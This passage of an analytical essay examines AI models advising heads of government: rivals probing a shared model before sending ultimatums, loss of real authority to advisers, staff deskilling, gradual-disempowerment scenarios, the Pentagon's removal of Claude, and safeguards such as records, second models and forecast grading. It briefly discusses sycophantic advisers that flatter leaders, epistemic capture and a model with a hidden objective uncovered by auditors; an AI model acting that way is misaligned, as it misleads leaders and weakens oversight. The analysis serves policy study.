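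Before sending an ultimatum, the rival's staff could also test fifty versions on the model and send the one that most often led the model to recommend concessions. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to run, the staff could do this on their own computers, and the developer would never see the questions.

In the game of chicken, being predictable can hurt or help. If A's government finds that the model almost always advises B to yield, A can stand firm at little risk and take the island. But if it finds that the model almost always advises B to stand firm, and B's leader is known to follow it, A has to yield. Schelling pointed out that a player can win the game by visibly giving up the ability to yield, and being known to follow a model that advises standing firm could have the same effect. A leader might therefore want the rival to know that he follows the model. But if both leaders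 use this tactic, neither yields and both get their worst outcome.

Both states can also try to predict each other at the same time. State A asks the model what it will advise state B, but that advice depends on what B expects A to do, which depends in turn on what the model advises A. Further reasoning won't always end this loop, because each prediction gives the other side a reason to change its move. The loop ends only at a pair of moves that neither side would change after seeing the other's. The game of chicken has two such pairs, one that favours A and one that favours B.

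Nobody has published evidence that a government has predicted a rival's decisions by consulting a similar model. To do so, it would need to know which version of the model the rival used, the model's standing instructions and the documents the rival's staff gave it. A government with access to all of that would probably also have the rival's emails, which could reveal the rival's plans more directly.

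### Secrets, instructions and national models

Governments have information that a public model lacks, and their AI advisers will increasingly use it. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that a president will eventually have a "Presidential Model". It suggests that such a system could have compiled the available intelligence during the Cuban missile crisis and perhaps predicted Soviet actions better. Two advisers with different secret files should share fewer mistakes, and a rival who lacks one adviser's files would find its advice harder to predict.

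This is the strongest reason to think that r is lower between rival governments than between two agencies of the same government. But secret files change the information a model has about a particular crisis. They may not change how it interprets threats or how readily it agrees with its user, because those tendencies come from training. Secret information can also be wrong. Lawfare notes that the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba. A model using that estimate would have made a mistake that Moscow, which knew its own troop numbers, would have avoided. Private data can therefore replace shared errors with the disagreement about relative strength that Blainey blamed for wars.

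Different instructions could also lead advisers to give different advice. Elbaum and Panter cut a model's escalation by more than half with a few dozen words, so two governments that wrote different instructions might get very different advice from the same product. But each government will probably tell its model to protect the national interest, take the rival's hostility seriously and be concise, which could lead both models to make the same errors about the other side. A common instruction can also make different models more alike, as when Chupilkin's request for reasons moved DeepSeek's scores towards those of its American competitors. Wu and others (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that changing the prompts or the randomness setting did not fix the lack of variety in code written by a single model.

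Many governments intend to use national models for sensitive work. According to the Harvard Gazette, Schneier told the Harvard panel that he expected governments to have their own AI for delicate negotiations, and named the model from Switzerland's national supercomputing centre as a forerunner. Russia already gives priority to domestic models in public administration. A national model protects against interference by a foreign supplier and makes it harder for a rival to obtain a copy. It protects less well against shared errors, because developers in different countries use some of the same text and training methods. In the studies of political advice, the answers from Chinese and American models did not divide by country.

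Those studies barely cover the subjects on which national models probably differ most. A Chinese model and an American one may agree about customs platforms but give opposite answers about Taiwan, because Chinese developers have to follow the state's line. Their errors on Taiwan would then be less alike, but could still encourage both sides to risk a conflict. This could happen if the Chinese model predicts that Washington will not fight for the island and the American one predicts that Beijing will not act on its threats.

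Two smaller rivals are perhaps more likely than the United States and China to be the first to consult similar models. Few countries can afford to build a leading model, and neighbours in a border dispute may well buy from the same American or Chinese company, or download the same free model. Smaller states also have fewer analysts who could notice that the model's advice was wrong.

The last objection is that leaders often ignore their advisers. This reduces the risk considerably, because a collision requires both leaders to follow the bad advice. If both receive the 95% forecast, and each independently acts on it half the time and otherwise yields, they will collide in 25% of such crises. If each acts on it one time in ten, they will collide in 1%. Nobody knows how often real leaders would act on such a forecast, though none of the leaders known to use chatbots appears to follow them routinely.

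Leaders are more likely to accept advice that matches their hopes, and in a confrontation each usually hopes that the other side will give in. A prime minister who overrules the model every week on tariffs may still believe it when it forecasts that the rival's ships will turn back, and the rival's leader may believe a similar forecast that the prime minister will back down.

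## When does advice become control of the decision?

A leader can sign every order and still control only a few of the decisions behind them. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how one person can keep formal authority, the right to decide, while real authority, or effective control, passes to someone else. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows much less than the subordinate and thinks they mostly want the same things does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to pick an alternative blindly. The subordinate then has real authority, although no law or job title has changed.

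In a small version of their model, a president faces a crisis with many possible responses, only two of which would work. One is worth 100 to him and the other is worth nothing. An AI adviser identifies the two workable responses 90% of the time, and there is an 80% chance that the one it recommends is the one worth 100. The other 20% covers flattery, a supplier's influence and anything else that pulls the advice away from his interests.

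The president's staff also study the crisis independently. If they succeed, which happens with probability E, he picks the right response himself. If they fail, he approves whatever the adviser recommends. His average result is

100E + (1 − E) × 0.9 × 0.8 × 100.

| | E = 60% | E = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The president decides on independent knowledge | 60% | 10% |
| The adviser's recommendation settles the matter | 36% | 81% |
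| Neither knows, and nothing happens | 4% | 9% |
| Average result for the president | 88.8 | 74.8 |
| Share of recommendations he overturns | 12% | 2% |

The adviser's share of the decisions more than doubles, but the president's average result falls by only about a sixth, so he could easily miss the change. He is also behaving sensibly, since approving a recommendation he can't check is worth 80 on average and refusing it is worth nothing.

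That changes if the wrong response would do serious harm. If its payoff were -500 instead of zero, approving unchecked advice would lose 20 on average. With these odds, the president should refuse once a wrong response would do more than four times as much harm as the right one would do good. Aghion and Tirole similarly note in a footnote that a superior who fears a disastrous option can withhold approval until the subordinate supplies information that rules it out. But this works only if the superior can verify the information, which is rarely possible when it concerns a rival's intentions.

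The model also predicts that a better adviser gives the president less reason to stay informed. In the example, each extra percentage point on E is worth 0.28 to him. If the adviser's 90% and 80% both rose to 95%, an extra point would be worth about 0.10. Studying the crisis takes time and staff, so he would reasonably study it less.

Bosses who lose control in a company gain something in return, because their subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect to be overruled less often. An AI adviser doesn't work harder when the president defers to it. The human staff could even work less, because a desk officer who expects the president to prefer the model's answer has less reason to spend a week developing his own.

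### How reliance deepens

Reliance could grow in steps, none of which looks like a decision to hand over control. Early advice turns out well, so staff check it less and ask for more. The office then needs fewer people who can answer the same questions, and stops replacing those who leave. Decisions come faster because there are fewer people to consult. Eventually the leader chooses only among options the system has produced.

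Each step should leave some trace that an observer could measure, but each trace also has a harmless explanation.

| Step | Observable sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good early results | Staff open the original sources less often. | The questions were easy ones. |
| More questions | Requests shift from background to verdicts. | Staff have learned what the system does well. |
| Fewer capable staff | An unaided assessment takes longer than it did a year ago. | The subject has become more complicated. |
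| Faster decisions | Less time passes between recommendation and approval. | Staff settle the doubts beforehand. |
| Missing options | The leader never picks anything outside the list. | The list was good. |

No government publishes such figures, so nobody can say how far any leader has gone through these steps.

The share of recommendations that a leader overturns is the most obvious measure of control, but it is easy to misread because a low share can result from either a loss of control or an excellent adviser. In the example, the share fell from 12% to 2% as the president lost his independent knowledge. But a president who was still independently informed 60% of the time would also overturn only 2% if the adviser's recommendations matched his interests about 97% of the time.

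A low share of overruled recommendations could also mean that the adviser anticipates what the leader will accept. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone counting overrulings has to correct for subordinates who don't propose what they expect the boss to reject. A sycophantic model would produce the same pattern without calculating what the leader would reject, leaving the leader in control but with very little advice.

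The share of recommendations that a leader overturns also leaves out options the leader never saw. In the model, the subordinate chooses which projects to reveal, and a leader can't overrule an omission they don't know about. Omissions matter because the list of options can determine the recommendation. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, stopped recommending force once Jensen and colleagues added a threat of force to its choices.

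Aghion and Tirole suggest other measures, such as whom the decisions benefit and "who gets courted in the organization". People who want something from a government usually know who decides. If ambassadors and lobbyists began to spend less effort on the foreign minister and more on the text that the ministry's model reads, that would be a fairly good sign that real authority had moved. The Pravda network's millions of articles, which hardly any people read, may be an early attempt to influence AI models in this way.

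### Do people lose the skill?

The third step assumes that people who rely on AI become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. In a 2025 Polish study, doctors working without AI found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% after they had begun using it routinely. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats this result only as a signal that needs further testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period.

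A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The remaining gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The results are consistent with a small loss of skill, though probably not with one as large as in Poland.

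The results for inexperienced doctors may be more relevant to a foreign ministry than those for experienced doctors. AI improved the inexperienced doctors' work while they had it, but the trial found no evidence afterwards that they had learned from it. Similarly, a junior analyst who drafts with a model for five years might produce good papers throughout and never learn to write one alone.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect. Spotting a growth on a screen is a visual skill that a doctor uses hundreds of times a year. Judging a foreign government draws on languages, history and personal contacts, which may fade more slowly. But a ministry might go years without noticing that its analysts had become worse at reading a rival's intentions, whereas a hospital can count missed growths.

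### The pressure from rivals

A government that saw all this happening could simply slow down. The argument that it won't has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI advice gives a state an advantage over its rivals.
2. Checking the advice takes time, which uses up part of the advantage.
3. Rivals will not wait.
4. Each state therefore checks less than it would if it had no rivals.

The American defence department has more or less adopted this reasoning. According to another article in The Cipher Brief, the strategy Hegseth signed in January 2026 held that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly.

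The first premise is true for some tasks. A ministry that gets good forecasts in ten minutes has an advantage over one that waits a week. But a ministry can have a good model without making better decisions. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases with known answers, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%. Access to the model barely improved the doctors' scores, which counts against the premise. But anyone who saw all three scores would also be tempted to remove the doctors, which is the pressure the argument describes.

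Whether the second premise holds depends on the decision. When a missile is in the air, a minute of checking uses up much of the time left to respond. A blockade takes days or weeks to assemble, so there is time to spend a few minutes reading a cargo manifest. A second assessment by people who haven't seen the first takes more work, and it is the check governments are most likely to cut.

On the third premise, there is more rhetoric about speed than sign of it in practice. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the "gap between prototype and trusted operational use". The article adds that armed forces need years to turn a new model into a military advantage, so a lead of a few months hardly matters. But governments can't see how much their rivals check AI advice, so they act on what they believe. Jedlička (2026),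 in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the sociologists' example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to. Similarly, two careful governments could each drop their checks because each believed the other already had.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't always follow. Suppose that 10% of an adviser's recommendations are wrong, that each wrong one does 100 units of harm, and that a check catches 80% of the errors. The check prevents an average of 8 units of harm per recommendation. If acting before the rival is worth 5 units, each state should keep checking whatever the other does. If it is worth 10, and acting second loses a state 10, each does better by skipping the check whatever the other does. Both then act equally fast, and each is 8 units worse off than if both had checked.

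The argument works where acting quickly matters more than catching errors. That is probably true of air defence and some targeting, but hardly ever of a decision to start a war. The Pentagon has not abandoned checking, either. According to the online magazine Savage Minds, its guidance of 31 August treats code written with AI as "unverified input" and keeps people accountable for it, though the guidance covers software, not intelligence reports.

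### Is control lost gradually?

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the most developed account of a slow loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and economies have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. They expect institutions to have less reason to look after people as AI replaces that participation, and decision-makers who keep people involved to lose out to those who don't. They doubt that people would notice in time and stop it, because pressure in one area spills into the others. They also expect politicians to ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, while people "nominally maintain sovereignty". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, politicians would keep formal authority but lose real authority.

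*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay posted online, accepts that most citizens could lose influence this way but doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they had all lost power, since truthful AI assistants could warn them. So few people could probably reach an agreement, especially as they would deal with one another repeatedly. According to the essay, they are more likely to end up with far too much power.

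The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. Human leaders are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that reliably served their citizens might govern better. If the handover caused problems, people could use AI to help deal with them as they appeared.

These are good objections to the claim that everyone will lose power, but they assume that leaders will have truthful AI and know that it is truthful. If a leader were under epistemic capture, the adviser would say that everything was fine. The essay partly concedes this in its own best case for the theory, in which people stop wanting AI to tell them the truth and buy systems that play down the danger. Sycophancy already pushes in that direction. On this point, the critics' case depends on how well a leader can check the adviser.

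Jedlička criticises scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People also resist, organise and change their minds, so a trend can stop, reverse or jump. The little evidence about leaders fits this well. Swedes objected when Kristersson said he used ChatGPT, and Koreans objected when Lee cited Gemini. Both reacted to public statements, however, and people can't object to AI's role in a staff memo if they don't know about it.

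A leader might lose control gradually but discover the loss suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which small disruptions weaken a society's resilience "until a critical event triggers a catastrophe". In the president's case, E could fall from 60% to 10% over several years, with no single day on which he lost control. He would find out when he wanted to reject a recommendation and nobody could offer him another. Some earlier moments are also easy to recognise, such as the closure of the last team that could write an assessment unaided, though the people in charge might see it as a routine saving.

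### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

A less ambiguous test of control is whether a government can remove a system it no longer wants. The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude is the best evidence so far. At the peak of the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk amid feud*. Claude was also part of Maven, the targeting platform.

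- **27 February 2026:** Trump and Hegseth announce measures against Anthropic, including a six-month phase-out. The war with Iran begins that weekend, and American forces use Claude in the strikes.
- **6 March:** A memo gives commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which would be until 2 September. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order covers systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. It allows exemptions only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists".
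- **8 June:** The Pentagon is still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).
- **11 September:** Some classified work still runs on Claude. The Pentagon expects to have moved all of it by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.
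- **25 September:** Defense One reports that Anthropic has lost its legal challenge (Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

The department therefore needed about seven months to remove Claude, although the president had ordered the removal and several rival companies wanted the work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk, Citing Policy Conflicts*. By the switch-off test, the military depended on Claude in the short term, because it could not have stopped using it within the first week of the war without some loss. The removal seems to be succeeding, so the military was not dependent in the long term.

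The delay may have come more from contracts and security approvals than from a loss of human ability. Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons for the Pentagon, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon was also replacing one model with others, which is presumably easier than going back to working without any.

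The two sides also disagreed about who controlled whom. The Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons concerned broad areas of use and left operational decisions alone. Both descriptions are partly right. A supplier that rules out two uses removes some of a government's options without choosing its targets, and this restricts the government more if it can't quickly replace the supplier. At least these restrictions were public, so the government could object to them.

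### Leaders who don't listen

The best reason to doubt that AI advisers will control leaders is that human advisers with secret information often fail to influence them. In June 1941, days before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Stalin received a warning from a source inside the German air ministry and wrote an obscene dismissal on the report. The political scientist Richard Betts concluded in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who read the reports, rather than the analysts who wrote them, usually made the worst mistakes.

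Paul Pillar coordinated American intelligence assessments on Iraq before the 2003 invasion. In his article *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he recalled that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment until a year into the war. The administration had already decided to invade and used intelligence mainly to win public support. A leader who uses an AI adviser mainly to justify decisions already made keeps real authority over them, however good or bad the adviser is.

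But these leaders mostly ignored advice they didn't want to hear. An AI adviser that agrees with its user is less likely to be ignored, and it can make a leader more certain without changing the decision. Leaders who reject an assessment's conclusion may still rely on its facts. Stalin could dismiss a report because he had many others from people who worked separately.

Politics also limits an adviser's influence. A prime minister whose AI adviser recommends giving up a disputed island still has to persuade a cabinet, a parliament and probably an angry public. Aghion and Tirole note that having several superiors with different aims makes a veto more likely and can give each superior more reason to investigate, but it can also let a subordinate play them off against one another. These political limits are weakest when a leader can order forces to act within hours. In Aghion and Tirole's model,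 superiors are also most likely to approve urgent decisions without investigating.

Competition hurts states that follow bad advice as well as states that act slowly. A government that enters and loses a war because of its AI adviser will probably check more carefully next time, and its rivals will learn from the mistake. This should slow the spread of careless reliance, but serious tests of the advice are rare. If a government follows one unchecked recommendation in a crisis each year, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, it has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a mistake. Its officials could reasonably take that record as evidence that the checks were unnecessary.

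## Which safeguards would help, and what does each leave uncovered?

If an AI adviser causes no obvious trouble for a few years, governments will be tempted to drop their checks on it, so it helps to know beforehand what each check is for. The proposed safeguards range from a rule for filing chatbot conversations to a pledge between nuclear powers. Most address one or two of the three dangers, and researchers have tested hardly any of them on governments.

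### Keeping the prompts

Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, told Trump in a letter of 28 October 2026 that his official chatbot conversations belong to the United States. They rely on the Presidential Records Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after disputes with Richard Nixon. The act gives the government ownership of material that the president and his staff create or receive in their official duties. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats say this covers both prompts and answers, on any service.

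The argument looks sound for a typed question about seizing a foreign president, but it is weaker for other parts of the Grok session. The Act exempts purely private papers, and Trump's lawyers could say that his questions about his legacy were private. If Musk typed the questions into his own account, the White House may have nothing to keep. Raskin and Garcia seem to have thought of this, because they asked for a briefing on ten subjects, including Trump's use of chatbots in front of outsiders such as Musk, according to International Business Times UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats After Report He Asked AI* (2026). They also asked whether suppliers can keep White House prompts or train models on them, MeriTalk reports.

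The White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law", an official told Politico, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. This is a weaker commitment than it seems, because on 1 April the Justice Department called that law, the Presidential Records Act, "invalid in its entirety", in an opinion that the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) quotes in its lawsuit. Judge John Bates disagreed and ordered the White House to comply, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports. His injunction covers the National Security Council and all the president's advisers, according to American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026), but it leaves out Trump and Vice President Vance, according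 to Law&Crime. It therefore requires an aide who asks a chatbot about Venezuela to keep the answer, but doesn't require the president to do the same. The administration has appealed, and the judges pressed its lawyer hard at a hearing on 16 October, according to Foretek (2026), in *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

There is no public sign that the White House gave the briefing by the 11 November deadline. In a letter about congressional investigations in general, made public that day, the White House counsel, Will Scharf, warned that threatening officials could amount to "blatant criminality", according to NPR's *White House warns Trump probes could be criminal* (2026). Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, can issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027. Scharf says that compliance will depend on the subpoena, and that the administration may claim executive privilege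 even over private individuals' conversations with Trump, according to UNN's *The White House is preparing to ignore subpoenas from Democrats in Congress* (2026). Such a claim could cover Musk's account of the session.

The Democrats may also have shifted their attention to other issues. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, keep a running list of what lawmakers plan to investigate. The entries from 23 November to 1 December are mostly about the chipmaker Nvidia, and none mentions the president's chatbots.

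If the White House did keep everything, later governments would benefit most. John Bellinger, a legal adviser in George W. Bush's White House, says Bush's staff sometimes requested Bill Clinton's papers to understand what Clinton had discussed with world leaders (KJZZ, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*, 2026). A future president might need to know that a predecessor's optimism about Iran came from a model with a known fault. The public would have to wait longer, because it normally can't request presidential records until five years after a president leaves office.

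Records can protect a sitting president only if someone on staff reads them. A small team could test for flattery by asking the model ten of the president's questions again each week, with his name and opinions removed. The team would also need to know the model's exact version and standing instructions, which a saved prompt doesn't include.

The administration argues that keeping records is a burden and could make advisers less candid. A transcript won't make a chatbot less candid, but it might discourage the president, who could switch to a private phone. A complete log of a president's questions would also be valuable to any foreign intelligence service.

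### Organised disagreement

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed exposing bad advice before a decision by having officials who favour different policies argue in front of the president, who listens, asks questions and then decides. George thought this would work only if the advocates had roughly comparable information, staff and influence, the president took part, and there was enough time for real argument. He also wanted a "custodian", such as the national security adviser, to strengthen the weaker side, find someone to argue for unpopular options and arrange independent checks of shared assumptions.

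AI could make the contest fairer, because a small agency with a good model can write a case as thorough as the Defense Department's. It also makes a sham contest more likely, since departments that all draft with the same model will share its facts and its list of options. The custodian would have to ask how each department wrote its paper and have at least one advocate work from the original sources without AI.

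A less demanding version is the devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against the favoured plan. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared groups that used one with groups that sought consensus. The groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business case. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again, which may matter to a prime minister who has to hold a cabinet together.

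Sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that a real dissenter stimulated a group's thinking more than an assigned one. In another experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave each member of 135 three-person groups only part of the information needed to choose the best job candidate. Groups whose members all first preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when no member had first preferred the right candidate.

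Leaders can also use a dissenter to reassure themselves. George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam, but Lyndon Johnson's circle came to treat him as its devil's advocate. James Thomson, who worked in government at the time, recalled in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that officials periodically asked Ball to make his case. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right and the others that they had heard the other side, but the war continued.

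There is some encouraging evidence for using a language model as a devil's advocate. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave groups a recommendation from one AI system and had a language model argue against it. They report that this could help groups judge when to rely on the recommendation, without adding much to their workload. But the groups were not governments and were not deciding about war, and a model would be an easy devil's advocate to ignore, since everyone knows it will argue for anything.

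Governments also use red teams, which study a plan as an opponent would. A red team could address the danger of two rivals receiving the same optimistic forecast by asking what advice the rival leader is probably getting from AI. However, a formal procedure doesn't guarantee better judgment. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use or not use a standard technique for weighing competing hypotheses. They found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and signs that it could make judgments less consistent.

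### A second model

Buying a second model is the easiest way for a government to get a second opinion, but it is also easy to do badly. A different supplier or country of origin is only weak evidence that the second model will make different mistakes, so the government has to measure how often both models are wrong on the same questions. It can test them on old questions from its own files, preferably ones whose answers never became public.

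Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they will share about four, and when the models agree they will be wrong about 6% of the time. If they share 12 errors, that figure rises to 14%, not much better than the 20% for one model alone. A hundred questions are enough to distinguish 12 shared errors from the four expected if errors are independent, but not to distinguish six from four.

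The second model is more useful for flagging possible errors than for choosing answers, because a disagreement between two models doesn't show which is right. With 12 shared errors, the two would disagree on 16 questions, and the main model would be wrong on eight of them. Independent models would disagree on 32, and the main model would be wrong on 16. They would therefore flag more errors but also create more work for staff, who would have to look into nearly a third of all questions.

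For that purpose, the best second adviser might be one that nobody would choose as the first, such as a slightly weaker model trained on different text, a simple statistical rule or a retired ambassador. Staff should put the question to it without mentioning the leader's opinion, since two models that both echo it will agree for the wrong reason. The measured overlap between the two advisers will also go out of date when either supplier updates its product, and a low overlap on routine questions may not last into a crisis.

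### Grading the forecasts

Records of past forecasts would show whether the main adviser deserves its position. The leader's staff would log each forecast before the event, with a probability, a deadline, a rule for deciding the outcome and the model's version. They would also log human analysts' estimates on the same questions. Someone who works for neither the analysts nor the supplier would grade both sets of forecasts, because people who can choose which forecasts to count will usually look good.

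Governments can check intelligence forecasts against what happened. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling which events would happen, but they were underconfident, and they hedged more on the forecasts that mattered most for policy. An agency that knew this could correct for it. It could also test an AI model for underconfidence or overconfidence.

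An adviser's track record would provide little evidence about how it handles rare crises, but a single crisis can produce many forecasts that can be checked. Before a blockade, an adviser could forecast whether the rival will recall its ambassador by Tuesday, move a second squadron by Thursday or accept talks within ten days. If the early forecasts prove wrong, the leader has a reason to distrust the later ones while there is still time to change course. These forecasts tend to succeed or fail together, so 20 of them provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones. Checking forecasts also doesn't test the adviser's recommendations, which may be wrong even when its forecasts are accurate.

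Keeping a log of the model's estimates takes little beyond staff time. The larger obstacle is political, because the log could leak and embarrass ministers, for example by showing that the model had estimated a 30% chance of success.

### Labels and names

The false report about the Chinese ship got as far as it did partly because readers couldn't see that a chatbot had inferred the cargo. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) propose five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. For transparency, they want more disclosure as a model's role moves from language to substance. Under this rule, an analyst who had a model infer a ship's cargo would have to say so clearly, preferably beside the claim.

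Fourie and colleagues give a fair example of labelling in their own paper. They disclose that a language model helped to collect and synthesise sources, wrote the first draft of the summary table and assisted with the final edit, and that they verified every factual claim. A note like that could be useful to a commander. The paper doesn't test whether the principles improve policy, though, and an ambitious analyst has an obvious reason not to disclose AI use. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI lost some of others' trust.

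The accountability principle requires a named person to answer for each decision a model contributes to. Some evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people using an automated aid in a simulated task made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.

But having a human author didn't stop the ship report. Readers can't tell from a name at the top of a ten-page report whether that person checked the sentence that matters, so a better rule would attach a name to each key judgment. The named person also needs access to the evidence, time to read it and permission to say no. Fourie and colleagues themselves say that accountability is possible only where control and rigour are already in place. Without them, the main effect of the rule is that a junior official can be blamed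 for errors.

Labelling assessments and naming a responsible official help prevent careless approval. These safeguards do much less to prevent capture, because a correctly labelled assessment can still reflect a bias that neither the reader nor the named official has noticed.

### Practising without AI

Fourie and colleagues' control principle requires institutions to remain able to work without the model, which they can confirm only by trying. Twice a year, a foreign ministry could give the same live question to two teams, one with its usual AI tools and one without any, and compare how long each takes and what each misses. Later events would show which team's forecast was better.

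Pilots offer the closest evidence on which skills to practise. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand had held up fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. By analogy, an analyst who has worked with a model for five years may still write good prose but be slow to notice that a source no longer makes sense.

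Leaders can practise on a smaller scale by writing down their own estimate before they see the model's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways, including this one, of making people think before accepting AI advice. These measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Leaders should also keep their estimate out of the prompt, or the model may repeat it.

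Exercises in which teams work without AI take staff time, and a busy ministry will cancel them first. They also remove only the AI that people can see. A team without chatbots may still read intercepts that software selected and translated, and years of AI-written briefings may have shaped its members' view of a country.

### State-built models

None of these habits gives a government much control over how the model became biased. Schneier said at Harvard that he expects a government-run model "won't unduly manipulate you" and won't be designed for profit, the Harvard Gazette reported. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, the Swiss model he mentioned, and released it in September 2025. They published the finished model, the training data and the methods, so anyone can inspect it or run a copy.

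Apertus's openness may matter more than its public ownership. In the auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues, only the teams with access to a model's inner workings and training data found its hidden objective. A ministry running its own copy of Apertus would have that access, and nobody outside the ministry could change the model's instructions overnight.

A ministry that used the open model Apertus would have a weaker adviser, since the larger version was well behind the best commercial models when it came out. A rival could also download the same model and test how it responds to an ultimatum before sending one. The ministry could make this harder by keeping its instructions and documents secret, but then outsiders could no longer inspect the whole system.

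Governments that can't build their own model can run a commercial or freely available one on their own computers. This keeps secret information on site and lets staff keep one version long enough to establish its track record. It doesn't change what the model learned in training, and the version they keep will gradually fall behind newer models.

Neither arrangement removes the problem of influence. When the state owns the model, a minister can pressure the people who train it, and an opposition party that later takes office inherits an adviser its opponents shaped. Switzerland has some protection because universities built its Apertus model at a distance from ministers. A government could go further by putting its model under an independent body, as many do with official statistics, and letting opposition parties commission their own tests. Nobody has shown that this would work for a secret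 adviser to a head of government.

American purchasing rules have the same problem. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that limits federal agencies to language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's standing instructions, which would help anyone worried about a repeat of the 2025 changes to Grok. But the order allows exceptions for national security systems, which are the most likely to produce advice about war.

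Somebody also has to decide what counts as neutral. Trump's order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, so suppliers know which leanings this government minds most. In February a coalition of more than 30 civic groups told the White House budget office that Grok's record was "patently incompatible" with the administration's own requirements, FedScoop reports. Several departments use Grok anyway. The groups may be wrong, but they can't find out through the rule, because the government in power judges whether its own purchases comply. The rule limits suppliers' influence mainly by giving more to the president, whom the adviser is supposed to correct.

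### Agreements between rivals

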